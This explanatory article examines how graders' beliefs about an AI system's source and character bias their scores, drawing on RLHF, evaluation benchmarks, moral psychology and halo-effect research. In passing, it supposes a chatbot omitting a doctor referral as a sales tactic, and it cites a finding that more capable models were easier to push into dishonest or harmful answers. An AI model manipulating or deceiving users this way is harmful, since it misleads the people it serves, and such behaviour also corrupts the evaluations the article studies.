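# How an AI system's perceived character affects the grades people give its answers

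## What is being measured when the same answer gets two grades?

In human evaluation of AI, people score, rank, approve or reject what an AI system produces. These graders may be paid annotators, professionals in the relevant trade or volunteers in an experiment. Developers use the grades to train models, rank systems and help decide whether a system is safe enough to release. In each case, they assume that the grade reflects the answer. But graders often know or believe something about where the answer came from, such as that a machine wrote it, that a particular company built the machine, or that the system is caring or manipulative. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments to find out whether such beliefs change the grade when the answer stays the same.

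### How people grade AI answers

The simplest grade is a number. When the company Cohere compared its language model Command A with competing models, annotators saw one prompt and two answers, and first gave each answer a score from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect), according to the technical report *Command A* (2025). Then they chose between the two, on a five-step scale with a tie in the middle. Cohere turned the choices into a win rate, counting a tie as half a win:

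win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

The company also shuffled the order of the two answers, since graders may favor an answer because of its position on the screen. So people who run these comparisons already expect things other than quality to affect graders' choices.

With enough paired comparisons, researchers can rank many systems at once. For *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of 240 freelance projects, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had graders compare the work of two AI agents at a time and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A gap of 400 points means the higher-rated agent is favored ten to one in a comparison.

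Training on human preferences also usually uses choices between two answers. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the two main steps of this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. First, people pick the better of two answers that a model has written to the same query, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to many such picks so that it gives any answer a number, or reward. Then they adjust the original model to make high-reward answers more likely. The Bradley–Terry formula usually links rewards to picks: if two answers have rewards r1 and r2, the grader picks the first with probability e^r1 / (e^r1 + e^r2). Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one gives about 73%. The formula has no term for what the grader believed about the author, so if that belief affected the picks, its effect is either left as noise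 or included in the reward for the text.

AI judges, language models that grade answers in place of people, now do some of this work because they are cheap. But the leading labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

Other grades are pass or fail. Mazeika and colleagues asked graders whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work as the commissioned job, and gave them a human professional's version for reference. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), 21 investment bankers rated work by AI agents, and a readiness rating of 4 or 5 counted as acceptable. Safety reviewers often make a similar yes-or-no decision about whether an output is harmful or whether a system may be used. When a pass-or-fail decision is based on a score, a small shift in the score changes the verdict only if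 it crosses the cut-off.

Two graders will often disagree about the same answer simply because they are different people. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts in the relevant occupation spent over an hour on each comparison and still agreed with one another only 71% of the time. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected 25 ratings for each answer on a 1-to-5 scale, graders nearly agreed on some answers and differed widely on others. A pair of unequal grades is therefore very little evidence that beliefs about the source affected them. To test for that effect, researchers have to randomly assign graders to different beliefs about the source and compare their average grades.

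### The text, the label and the character

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a lump under the skin, and a grader scores the reply. The grader reads the medical advice and also sees the expressed style, which is the reply's tone, warmth and confidence. The grader may also have a source label, which is whatever they have heard about who or what produced the answer, such as "an assistant from a hospital" or "an assistant from a supplement seller". From the reply or the label, the grader may form an impression of the system as attentive, honest or out to sell something. This impression is the attributed character, and the system may or may not have those traits.

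Both the source label and the text of an answer can shape how people perceive an AI system's character. The label and the perceived character are easy to confuse because many experiments use the first to create the second. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reviews earlier work in which warm and competent messages were more persuasive, and in which warmth nudged people toward accepting an AI's answer when they were very uncertain. One grader might give a reply an extra point because it is kind, while another might give it an extra point because somebody said beforehand that the system cares about its users. The first grader's point came from the text, though it is debatable whether a score for medical accuracy should include it. Both graders may have the same picture of the system, but only the second shows a label effect, meaning a difference in grade that the source label causes while the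 text stays fixed.

Studies differ in how much graders know about the source of the work. *GDPval* had experts rank unlabeled work, while the graders in *Remote Labor Index* knew which version was the human reference.

### Warmth and competence

Psychologists who study first impressions have found that two dimensions, warmth and competence, account for most of the character people attribute to others. *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, a 2007 review by Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, defines warmth as perceived intent, including friendliness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality, and competence as perceived ability, including intelligence, skill and efficacy. The review cites work from Bogdan Wojciszke's laboratory in which the two dimensions accounted for 82% of the variance in how people perceived everyday social behavior.

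Warmth seems to take priority over competence. People judge it faster, and it determines whether an impression is good or bad, while competence determines how good or how bad. According to Fiske and colleagues, one mean act can also destroy a reputation for warmth, because observers attribute it to the person's real disposition, whereas a reputation for competence survives a few blunders. If the same holds for machines, a label that impugns an AI system's motives should do more lasting damage to its reputation than one that reports a few mistakes.

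At least the two dimensions carry over to machines. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine studies with 3,300 participants in total. In one of them, 99 people wrote freely about systems such as Siri, AlphaGo and Netflix's recommender, and a dictionary program sorted their words. About 9% of the content concerned warmth and 11% competence, which is high compared with other common dimensions of impressions. Participants saw systems as warmer when their goals lined up with human interests, and as more competent when they operated without human direction. A source label can easily convey both. A company's name, for instance, may suggest whose interests the system serves. *The silicon service spectrum*, a study of chatbots, also found that people perceive their interactions mainly along these two dimensions.

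The impressions people bring with them can also change quickly. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 people in the United States between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ..." and kept 11,790 usable metaphors. The most common compared AI to a tool (10%), a brain (10%) or a search engine (9%). Friends, teachers, genies and gods were rarer, and 57 people chose a thief. The researchers then used language models to score the metaphors for human-likeness, warmth and competence. They based human-likeness on a model's estimate of whether "he" or "she" fitted the sentence better than "it". For warmth and competence, they measured how close each metaphor was to lists of words that earlier work had linked to those qualities.

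Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Participants compared AI less often to computers and search engines and more often to assistants, friends and teachers. The warmth figure is a relative rise in an average on a scale from −1 to 1, so if the starting average was small, the 41% rise could be a small change. The scores also come from the wording of the metaphors, not from asking participants how warm they thought AI was. Still, the metaphors were somewhat related to trust in AI. Demographics and AI use accounted for 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%.

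Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that surveys of this kind can't establish cause, and nobody in the study graded an answer. But the study makes it plausible that a grader who knows only that "an AI" wrote something already has a character in mind, and that this character was somewhat different for graders in 2024 than in 2023.

### Holding the text still

To find out whether a source label affects grades, researchers need to change only the label. In a same-text experiment, they randomly assign graders to see identical text under different source labels.

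Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in ninety-nine styles. They had GPT-4 write its own versions of thirty of these, then asked 556 people whether Queneau's passage or GPT-4's better matched the style. Some participants saw no authors' names, some saw the true ones, and some saw them swapped. People chose GPT-4's passage 47.8% of the time with the true names and 61.5% of the time with the names swapped. Both groups read the same passages, so the labels must account for the gap of 13.7 percentage points, unless it arose by chance, which is very unlikely for a gap that size in a sample this large.

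Even a clean design like this doesn't show which aspect of the label mattered. The human label named Queneau, a celebrated author, so his reputation may have mattered as well as his being human. Haverals and Martin also tried plainer labels, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and got the same pattern, but they tested these only on AI judges.

In a same-system experiment, all participants talk to the same chatbot, but the researchers describe it to one group as, say, caring and to another as manipulative. This is closer to how people meet AI systems, and it is good evidence of how a description affects the whole encounter. But the conversations can diverge. Someone who expects a caring system may confide more and so give it more to respond to, while someone who expects manipulation may set traps for it or leave early. The two have then read different replies, and a gap in their ratings could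 come from the description, the replies or both. The design is therefore weaker evidence that people grade identical outputs differently. Researchers can partly separate the two effects by showing the transcripts to new graders who never heard the descriptions. If the new graders also prefer the "caring" conversations, then the text itself did change.

The participants in both designs are mostly members of the public. The bankers in *BankerToolBench* and the occupational experts in *GDPval* have more relevant knowledge, but it isn't obvious whether that would shrink a label effect.

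### A worked example

Take two invented answers, X and Y, and two invented system names, A and B. Four random groups of graders each score one answer under one name, out of ten, with these averages:

| | Under name A | Under name B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Answer Y | 6.0 | 5.4 |

Within each column, answer X scores 1.0 higher than answer Y under either name, which is the text effect. Within each row, the same answer scores 0.6 higher under name A, which is the label effect.

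Now suppose that A actually wrote X and B actually wrote Y, and that someone compares the two answers with the true names showing. The graders give 7.0 and 5.4. Whoever reports the result will put A ahead by 1.6 and attribute the whole lead to quality, though more than a third of it comes from the name. If B had written X and A had written Y, the same graders would have given 6.4 and 6.0, and B's better answer would have won by only 0.4. In that case, a label effect above 1.0 would have made the worse answer win.

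The error disappears when both answers carry the same name, since 7.0 minus 6.0 and 6.4 minus 5.4 both give the text effect of 1.0. This matters for training, where the grader often compares two answers from one model. The label can change which answer wins only if it helps some kinds of answer more than others, for example if a reputation for kindness made graders forgive vague answers but not wrong ones. In the invented numbers, the label adds the same amount to every answer. With real grades the label effect may vary between answers, and researchers would then have to report it answer by answer or as an average.

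Whether a gap of 0.6 is large depends on the scale and on how widely graders differ, so researchers usually convert such gaps into a standardized difference, d. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, which measures their typical spread. If the standard deviation is 1.5, a gap of 0.6 gives d = 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. If it is 3, the same gap gives d = 0.2. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a random rating under name A is higher than a random rating under name B about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the name made no difference. When people choose between answers instead of rating them, there is no spread of ratings to divide by, so researchers who compare percentages often use a related measure, Cohen's h. It was 0.28 for the human participants of Haverals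 and Martin.

Even a small d can determine whether an answer passes. If the pass mark in the invented example were 6.5, answer X would pass under name A and fail under name B, whether d was 0.4 or 0.2.

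## Why do people judge the agent as well as the act?

Label effects should be no surprise if people habitually judge whoever did something along with what they did. Moral psychologists have studied this habit for decades, mostly with short stories about human wrongdoers. In *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015) argue that people often judge an act partly by what it seems to reveal about the agent's character. Most AI grading is not moral judgment, but a safety reviewer who decides whether a reply is deceptive or manipulative is answering nearly the same question as the participants in these studies.

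### What the account claims

Moral psychology borrowed its main theories from consequentialists, who judge an act by its results, and deontologists, who judge it by rules and duties. Virtue ethicists focus instead on what sort of person someone is, and Uhlmann and colleagues think that ordinary people are closer to this third school. Their explanation is that character outlasts any single act and helps predict who will cooperate and who will cheat. People therefore want to know about others' character, especially their integrity and empathy, and they judge it quickly and on little evidence.

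People learn more about an agent's character from some acts than from others. Stealing seems more revealing than giving to charity, because a donor may only want to look good. Rare acts, extreme acts and acts that require a sacrifice also seem revealing. An almost harmless act can therefore provoke more anger than a harmful one if it seems to reveal a worse character.

Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011), in *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, tested this with executive pay. They told 81 adults that a company was choosing between two similar candidates for chief executive. One wanted $2 million a year, and the other wanted $1 million plus a signing bonus worth $40,000. Depending on the version, the bonus was cash, a marble table, or a marble table engraved with his portrait. Participants rated their preference on a scale from −3 to 3, where positive numbers favored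 the cheaper candidate. The average rating was 0.83 when the bonus was cash, −0.54 when it was the plain table and −1.04 when it was the engraved one.

The bonus cost the same each time, so its price can't explain why participants would have paid nearly a million dollars more to avoid hiring the man who wanted the table. Participants also rated how much each request revealed about the candidate, and these ratings statistically accounted for about a fifth of the effect, which leaves room for other explanations. For example, someone who prefers a marble table to $40,000 may simply seem bad with money, which is a reasonable worry about a chief executive.

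Another experiment, which Uhlmann and colleagues summarize, separates the amount of harm from what the harm reveals about the person causing it. Participants read about either a bigoted manager who mistreated only his Black employees or a misanthropic one who mistreated everybody. The bigot harmed far fewer people, yet participants thought his behavior revealed more about his character. The more revealing they found it, the worse they thought of him, while there was no such relationship for the misanthrope. But discrimination is also a wrong in itself, so some of the extra hostility toward the bigot could come from people's judgment of the act.

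### When the act and the person get different verdicts

The account also predicts that people will sometimes think worse of the person whose act they consider less immoral. Tannenbaum and colleagues showed this with two men who learn that their girlfriends have been unfaithful. One beats up his girlfriend and the other beats up his girlfriend's cat. In the first experiment, 68 undergraduates compared the men on seven-point scales, where 4 was neutral and higher numbers were worse for the man who beat the cat. On average, they rated beating the woman as the more immoral act (3.04) but thought the man who beat the cat had the worse character (4.47). Participants also thought that beating a cat was rarer, but this didn't explain the result.

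People may answer oddly when they see two such cases side by side, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 273 adults who each read about only one man and judged either his act or his character. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the attack on the cat as less wrong than the other man's act (73 against 80, d = 0.35), but they rated the man who attacked the cat as having a worse character (61 against 51, d = 0.50).

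The character questions were rather narrow. In the second experiment, participants rated how sadistic and cruel the man was and whether he had normal human feelings, so someone could call the cat-beater colder without thinking him worse overall. Uhlmann, Zhu and Diermeier, in *When Actions Speak Volumes*, avoided this problem by asking directly about moral character, in a more ordinary setting. Their 82 participants read about one manager who punched a coworker and another who muttered to himself a racial slur about a coworker. Those who judged the acts thought the punch was clearly worse. Those who judged the men thought the one who used the slur had the worse character, though by a smaller margin (p = 0.04; a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if there were no real difference).

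People can also judge the act and the agent differently when they approve of the act. In a study that Uhlmann and colleagues describe, a hospital administrator bought equipment that would save many future patients instead of paying for a young boy's operation. Participants praised the decision but thought less of the administrator as a person, though they rated him a better leader than one who saved the boy.

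These results are partly reassuring for anyone who relies on human graders. People can hold separate opinions of an act and an agent, so a grader could distrust an AI system and still score its answer fairly. But the score becomes unfair when the grader's opinion of the system changes their judgment of the answer.

### What a known character does to the verdict

In the experiments so far, participants learned what someone had done and inferred his character. A grader who has heard that a system is manipulative does the reverse, starting with a belief about the system's character and using it to judge an answer.

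Thinking about a person's character first can make the person's act look worse. In the same paper as the slur and the punch, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 249 Americans to compare stealing a car with privately defacing a picture of Martin Luther King Jr. Half said which act was more immoral and then which showed worse character, and the other half answered in reverse order. Defacing the picture was judged the worse act by 37% of those asked about the acts first and 51% of those asked about character first, though both groups had the same information about the vandal. Of those who started with the acts, 63% called the theft worse, but 59% then said the vandal had the worse character, which suggests that the effect of question order didn't come from a wish to seem consistent. If this carries over to AI, asking people how trustworthy a system is before they grade its answer could change the grade.

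An older experiment kept the act fixed and changed the reason for it. In *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992), 174 psychology students read about John, who drives at about 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone and hits another car at an intersection. He is hurrying home to hide something from his parents, which is an anniversary present in one version and a vial of cocaine in the other. Something else also contributes to the accident, either spilled oil, a branch covering the stop sign, or another driver who ignores the sign. Asked for the primary cause of the accident, 43 of 87 students named John when he was hiding the present, and 69 of 87 did when he was hiding the cocaine.

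The contents of the package can't have affected John's brakes, yet the students who read about the cocaine also rated him as more of a cause of the accident (6.5 against 5.7 out of 10) and as more responsible for it (7.0 against 6.1). They didn't clearly award the injured driver more money, so the motive affected their judgments about the accident more than the compensation they chose.

The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about character. First, as Nadler (2012) points out in *Blaming as a Social Process*, readers may have pictured John as high on cocaine or distracted by worry. She describes an earlier study of her own that avoids this problem. In it, a man named Sam keeps oxygen tanks in his shed, a cigarette butt lands nearby, and the explosion kills a boy. People blamed Sam more, and saw him as more of a cause, if he kept the oxygen to help his football team cheat than if he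 kept it for his sick daughter. Second, both studies varied the agent's motive, and a good purpose can justify taking a risk.

To isolate the effect of character, researchers have to describe conduct unrelated to the harm. Nadler reports that Alicke did this in 1994 with a story about Jack, who seriously injures someone by pushing him during an argument. Participants blamed Jack more if they had read that he drove past a stranded motorist and avoided volunteering at a homeless shelter than if they had read that he helped in both cases. Nadler then tested milder traits, such as reliability and generosity, in a case where somebody dies. Although the story stated what the agent knew and intended, people saw the harm as more intentional and more foreseeable when the agent was less virtuous, and possibly as caused more by him. Negative emotion seemed to account for the effect.

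When Nadler made the difference in character explicit, people held the good and the bad agent equally responsible. She concludes that people don't use character deliberately. Graders may therefore be unable to report such a bias, and might disown it if someone pointed it out.

### Intentions and memory

Beliefs about character may affect judgments of intention even when the agent has said what he intended. In the best-known case, a company executive who cares only about profit launches a product knowing that it will harm the environment, and most people say he harmed it intentionally. If the product will instead help the environment, most people say he didn't help it intentionally, although in both versions he says he doesn't care about the environmental effect. According to *Are Morally Bad Directors More Culpable?*, this asymmetry has replicated across many scenarios, cultures and age groups.

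The cause of the asymmetry is less certain. Uhlmann and colleagues cite statistical modeling in which the values participants saw in the executive explained their answers better than how good or bad they thought his actions were. But the modeling can't show that participants formed these impressions of his values before they reached their answers. *Are Morally Bad Directors More Culpable?* describes the asymmetry as still poorly understood after fifteen years of research.

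A person's motives can also distort how others remember plain facts. In another study that Uhlmann and colleagues review, people read about a customer who left a restaurant without paying. They remembered the bill as larger if he had left without paying on purpose than if he had forgotten to pay. This could matter for graders who read a long answer or conversation and then score it partly from memory.

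### Bias or reasonable inference?

On a rival view, people blame someone for what they did and what was in their mind at the time, and character matters only as evidence of their state of mind. Malle (2014) separates judgments of events from judgments of agents, and treats blame as a judgment of an agent that builds on a prior judgment of the event. If a shopper leaves without paying for ice cream, a history of dishonesty makes it more likely that she meant to, so anyone who blames her more is making an ordinary inference about her intentions. Alicke (2000), by contrast, regards biases of thought and motivation as central to blame.

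The two views make different predictions when the agent's intention is already known. If character is only evidence about intention, it should no longer affect people's judgments. Earlier results were mixed. In a 2021 study by Justin Sytsma, for example, the effect of character disappeared once the story made the agent's motives and intentions clear. Murray, O'Neill and colleagues tested the question again in *Blame for Hum(e)an beings*, using three preregistered experiments, with designs and analyses fixed in advance.

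In the first study, 151 people read that Jim took his roommate's ice cream or spoiled a TV show for him, either by accident or on purpose. They rated how much the roommate should blame him. Then they learned that Jim had a relevant virtue or vice, such as honesty or dishonesty, and could revise the blame on a scale from −3 to 3. Learning of a vice raised blame by 1.76 on average, and learning of a virtue lowered it by 0.52. The changes were about the same size whether or not Jim had acted intentionally. So character affected blame even when people could learn little from it about his intentions.

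The second experiment, with 159 people, went against a strong version of the person-centered account, which predicts that any vice will increase blame. Traits relevant to the wrong, such as selfishness, moved blame by 0.76 in the expected direction. Irrelevant traits, such as poor hygiene, moved it by 0.14, which was indistinguishable from zero, even though participants generally found both kinds of vice equally undesirable. In the third experiment, with 351 people, the effect depended partly on whether participants thought the theft showed what Jim was like "deep down inside". Murray and colleagues conclude that people use character both to guess at intentions and to judge whether a wrong was typical of the person or a lapse.

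This is good evidence that intention isn't the whole explanation, but the method may exaggerate the effect. If an experimenter tells people about Jim's dishonesty and immediately asks whether they want to change their answer, they may assume they should. The result is also hard to reconcile with Nadler's finding that people judge more evenly when a difference in character is made explicit. The wrongs in the studies differ in severity, and Murray and colleagues expect character to matter most for minor wrongs, which a decent person might occasionally commit.

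Even if character has a direct effect, that effect may not be a mistake. Uhlmann and colleagues argue that people are often right to let character influence other judgments, particularly when they don't know exactly what happened or when a trait reliably predicts bad behavior. Cruelty to animals, for instance, predicts later violence. On this view, many apparent errors in moral judgment are sensible ways of deciding whom to trust.

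This defense works better for some grading tasks than others. If a grader can't check a medical claim, the reputation of its source is evidence, and there is a statistical case for using it. If the grader has been asked whether a calculation is correct and can check every line, the author's character is as irrelevant as the cocaine in John's car. The same inference may also be reasonable when deciding whether to use a system but wrong when scoring one of its answers, since the score is supposed to measure the quality of that answer.

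### Does the account apply to machines?

All the agents in these experiments were human. The account applies to an AI system only if people see it as having a lasting character. To blame it as they blamed Jim, they may also have to see it as a moral agent, something that can act on its own intentions and be held responsible for them.

The warmth ratings reported by McKee and colleagues and the metaphors collected by Cheng and colleagues suggest that people see something like moral character in AI systems, though they don't all see the same character. For example, someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine will probably blame a false answer on bad data, while someone who thinks of it as a thief may suspect deliberate deception.

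People can see an AI system as warm without believing it is a moral agent, just as they can call a website untrustworthy without thinking it intends anything. Neither warmth ratings nor metaphors show whether people would blame an AI system for its answers. If they see no intentions in the system, they may blame the company that built it, and the company's reputation could then affect the grade instead of the system's.

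The practical reason for judging character is to predict what an agent will do next, and that applies at least as strongly to a chatbot, whether or not it has a mind. The same model answers many people, so one deceptive reply is a warning about its replies to everyone else. But a developer can retrain or replace the model, and then what people have learned about it may no longer be true.

The type of grade probably matters too. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, describes how people rely on mental states to different degrees when they judge wrongness, blame, punishment, praise and character. Grades for AI answers may vary in a similar way. Suppose again that someone asks a chatbot about a lump under the skin, and that it recommends a supplement without mentioning a doctor. The omission may look like carelessness if the grader believes a hospital runs the chatbot, but like a sales tactic if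 the grader believes a supplement seller does. A grader can tell from the text whether the reply left out something important, but judging whether it is manipulative requires a view of its purpose, which the source label supplies. If the results of Murray and colleagues carry over, a reputation for manipulation should therefore lower grades for honesty and safety more than grades for grammar.

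## How does one impression spread to other ratings?

Research on how people rate one another suggests that a chatbot's reputation for manipulation could lower even its grades for grammar. A good overall impression of someone raises the ratings of their separate qualities (the halo effect), and a bad one lowers them (the horn effect).

### Thorndike's officers

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, after studying how army officers rated their men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character. He calculated the correlations between the ratings. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. According to *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early handbook, in one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence had a correlation of 0.58 with leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique.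 When eight judges rated the men, the average correlation between general ability as an officer and flying ability, a very specialized skill, was 0.67.

Thorndike thought such correlations "too high and too even". Intelligence may well help someone lead, but it is hard to see why it would correlate almost as strongly with physique. He concluded that the officers had formed a general opinion of each man and let it influence every rating.

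This was a reasonable guess, but the correlations alone can't confirm it, since the fitter cadets may really have been somewhat brighter. The correlations also can't show where an officer's general opinion of a man came from. *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects* (Makin, Taylor and Macpherson, 2025) describes the officers as judging almost solely by appearance, but the ratings could look the same if the officers had started from a man's intelligence or manners.

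### A warm lecturer and a cold one

To show that an impression changes ratings, researchers have to change the impression without changing the quality being rated. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) tried to do this in *The Halo Effect* with two filmed interviews of the same lecturer, a Belgian with a fairly strong accent. He was friendly and welcomed discussion in one interview, while in the other he was cold, allowed little discussion and set weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. Each of the 118 psychology students in the study watched one interview, about seven minutes long, and rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

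Participants liked the warm lecturer much more (5.5 against 3.2 on an eight-point scale). Most who saw him act warmly also found his appearance appealing, while most who saw him act coldly found it irritating. Opinions of his mannerisms split similarly. About half of the warm group liked his accent, but hardly anyone in the cold group did. If the groups were of equal size, the reported statistics imply a d of about 0.9 for appearance and 0.7 for accent, both large effects.

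Perhaps he smiled more when playing the warm lecturer. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. This is some reassurance, but so small a group could easily miss a moderate difference, and without sound the students couldn't tell whether his accent changed.

The students didn't notice the influence. Of the 34 whom the researchers asked, most said that liking or disliking the lecturer hadn't affected their other ratings. The researchers asked another 56 whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him, and those who had seen the cold lecturer said that these had made them like him less. Nisbett and Wilson think these students had the influence backwards, although they concede that the students could have been partly right if his accent really was unpleasant.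 Most students stuck to their denials in interviews afterwards, some angrily. This fits Nadler's suggestion that people don't use character deliberately.

The experiment also separated two kinds of halo effect. In the weaker kind, people use a general impression to fill a gap in their knowledge or interpret something ambiguous. "Impetuous," for example, suggests different behavior in a friendly person than in an angry one. Similarly, a grader who can't check a drug dose may give a trusted chatbot the benefit of the doubt. In the stronger kind, the impression changes how people judge something in plain view, as when a grader finds a chatbot's sentences clearer because they trust it.

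### The same essay with a different photograph

Landy and Sigall's 1974 experiment is closer to the grading of AI answers, because people graded a piece of writing. Sixty male undergraduates read either a well-written or a poorly written essay. A third of them saw a photograph of an attractive woman who had supposedly written it, a third saw an unattractive woman, and a third saw no photograph. On a scale from 1 to 9, they gave these average grades:

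| | Attractive author | No photograph | Unattractive author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good essay | 6.7 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Poor essay | 5.2 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

The attractive author's photograph raised the good essay's score by 0.8 points and the poor essay's by 2.5, compared with the unattractive author's. The size of the effect therefore varied with the essay's quality. The good essay beat the poor one by 1.5 points with the attractive author and by 3.2 with the unattractive one.

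Most of the difference was a horn effect, in which a bad impression lowers other ratings. Compared with no photograph, the attractive one added 0.1 points to the good essay and 0.5 to the poor one, while the unattractive one took away 0.7 and 2.0. Without the no-photograph grades, readers could easily mistake the whole gap for a reward for beauty.

As Nisbett and Wilson point out, the students had everything they needed to judge the essay on its own merits. With sixty students split across six conditions, each average rests on only about ten people, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. All the graders were men and all the supposed writers were women, so attraction may have affected the grades in a way it wouldn't with a chatbot.

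Experience with rating doesn't seem to prevent horn effects. Abikoff and colleagues (1993) had elementary school teachers watch films of child actors and rate how often the children behaved hyperactively. The teachers were accurate about a child who acted hyperactive, but they overrated the hyperactivity of a child who acted only defiant.

### Real correlation and halo error

Researchers define "halo" differently. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) gives the usual definition, in which an overall evaluation influences ratings of particular qualities, and a broader one from Cooper (1981), in which halo is a correlation between two independent qualities. Correlations are hard to interpret because many good qualities really do go together. A chatbot that understands medicine well, for example, tends to give more useful and less dangerous answers, so halo error is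 only the part of the correlation that comes from the grader.

A little arithmetic shows how large that part can be. Suppose that people grade many answers for helpfulness and safety, and that each rating is the sum of the real quality and the grader's general impression:

helpfulness rating = real helpfulness + impression

safety rating = real safety + impression

Let real helpfulness and real safety be unrelated, each with a variance of 1 (variance is the standard deviation squared). Let the impression be unrelated to both, with a variance of 0.5. Each rating then has a variance of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The two ratings have only the impression in common, so their covariance, which measures how much they vary together, is 0.5. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

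0.5 / (√1.5 × √1.5) = 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33

So two unrelated qualities appear to be related. In general, an impression with variance h produces a correlation of h / (1 + h). For halo error alone to produce Thorndike's correlation of 0.51 between intelligence and physique, h would have to be about 1.04, meaning the judge's general opinion of the cadets varied about as much as the cadets themselves did on either quality.

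If the real qualities have a correlation of r, and h measures the halo error, the ratings have a correlation of (r + h) / (1 + h). The ratings have a correlation of 0.33 when r is 0 and h is 0.5, but also when r is 0.33 and there is no halo error, so nobody could tell these two cases apart from the ratings. Halo error can also hide a negative correlation. If r is −0.3 and h is 0.5, the ratings have a correlation of 0.13.

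This spread could matter for AI because safety and capability don't always rise together. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) compares people's grades for a few models with the models' scores on automatic tests. In most areas, models with better test scores also got better grades from people. But models that did better on most of the tests tended to get worse grades for safety and for resisting attempts to draw out dishonest or harmful answers. This may be because more capable models are easier to push into bad behavior, but the study covers too few models to settle that.

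### Forms that ask for everything at once

Developers often want several grades for one answer. *Artificial Hivemind* includes a form for an AI judge with questions on whether a response helps the user achieve their goal (helpfulness), contains harmful content (harmlessness) and accurately reflects the user's request (honesty). As worded here, the helpfulness and honesty questions overlap, so answers to them would probably correlate even without halo error.

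When a person fills in such a form, the three grades may look like separate checks even though one impression has influenced them all. Adding the grades together increases that impression's share of the result. In the invented example, the impression accounts for a third of the variance in a single rating (0.5 of 1.5). If a third unrelated quality, honesty, is included and the three ratings are summed, the real qualities contribute a variance of 3 to the total. The impression enters three times, and tripling a quantity multiplies its variance by nine, so it contributes 4.5, or 60% of the total variance. Adding questions normally makes a score more reliable, but here it makes the score reflect the grader's general impression more closely.

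Adding graders helps only if their impressions differ. Averaging ten people with independent impressions cuts the impression's variance from 0.5 to 0.05 and the false correlation from 0.33 to about 0.05. If all ten have the same impression because they read the same source label, averaging doesn't help. If a label raises every grade for one system by the same amount, the correlations among that system's grades won't change, so anyone who checks only correlations will miss the bias.

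### When success makes a robot seem kind

An impression can also come from how things turned out for the person giving the rating. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reanalyzed two experiments in which people searched buildings with a simulated robot. The robot entered each building first and advised whether to put on protective gear. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the game. The experimenters had scripted when the robot's advice would be right or wrong, so differences in success among people with the same version of the robot came from their choices to follow or ignore the advice.

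Afterwards, participants rated the robot's benevolence on a seven-point scale, with statements such as "The robot is concerned about my welfare." Those who had made more correct choices gave it higher ratings, even after the researchers adjusted for the version of the robot and how often people followed its advice. In the first experiment, with 199 people and 24 choices, each extra correct choice was associated with a rating about 0.13 points higher. In the second, with 159 people and 45 choices, the difference was 0.10 points.

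The results for other qualities were weaker. Better performers rated the robot's integrity higher in the first experiment but not in the second, and there was only weak evidence that performance was linked to ratings of its ability.

One explanation is that success put people in a good mood, which carried over to their ratings of the robot. But the original experimenters did not randomly assign who succeeded, and they collected the data for another purpose. More attentive people may have both chosen better and noticed more of the advice's merits. People who followed the advice also tended to choose correctly, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate statistically. Still, Gurney and colleagues give some reason for caution about ratings users submit after a task, since someone whose code runs may call the chatbot caring for reasons that have little to do with its replies.

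### When a good reputation backfires

Halo effects are a form of assimilation, in which people's ratings move toward what they expected. The rival prediction is contrast, in which ratings move away from expectations. For example, someone who hears that a chatbot is brilliant may find an ordinary answer disappointing and grade it lower than if they had heard nothing about the chatbot.

Suppose an answer would get 6 out of 10 with no label, and the label leads graders to expect an 8. One simple way to write both predictions is:

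grade = 6 + k × (8 − 6)

Graders assimilate and give 6.4 if k is 0.2, but contrast and give 5.6 if k is −0.2. A common proposal is that people assimilate when the gap between expectation and experience is small or the quality is hard to judge, and contrast when the gap is obvious. If half the graders assimilate and half contrast, the average stays at 6, so an experiment that compares only averages will show no label effect even though the label changed every grade.

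Landy and Sigall's results look like assimilation, since the attractive author's poor essay got a slightly higher grade than the same essay with no photograph. But a photograph sets no clear standard for an essay, while calling an AI "the most accurate medical assistant available" sets one that a single wrong dose would obviously fail to meet. Experimenters have since tested both predictions by introducing the same chatbot with different metaphors.

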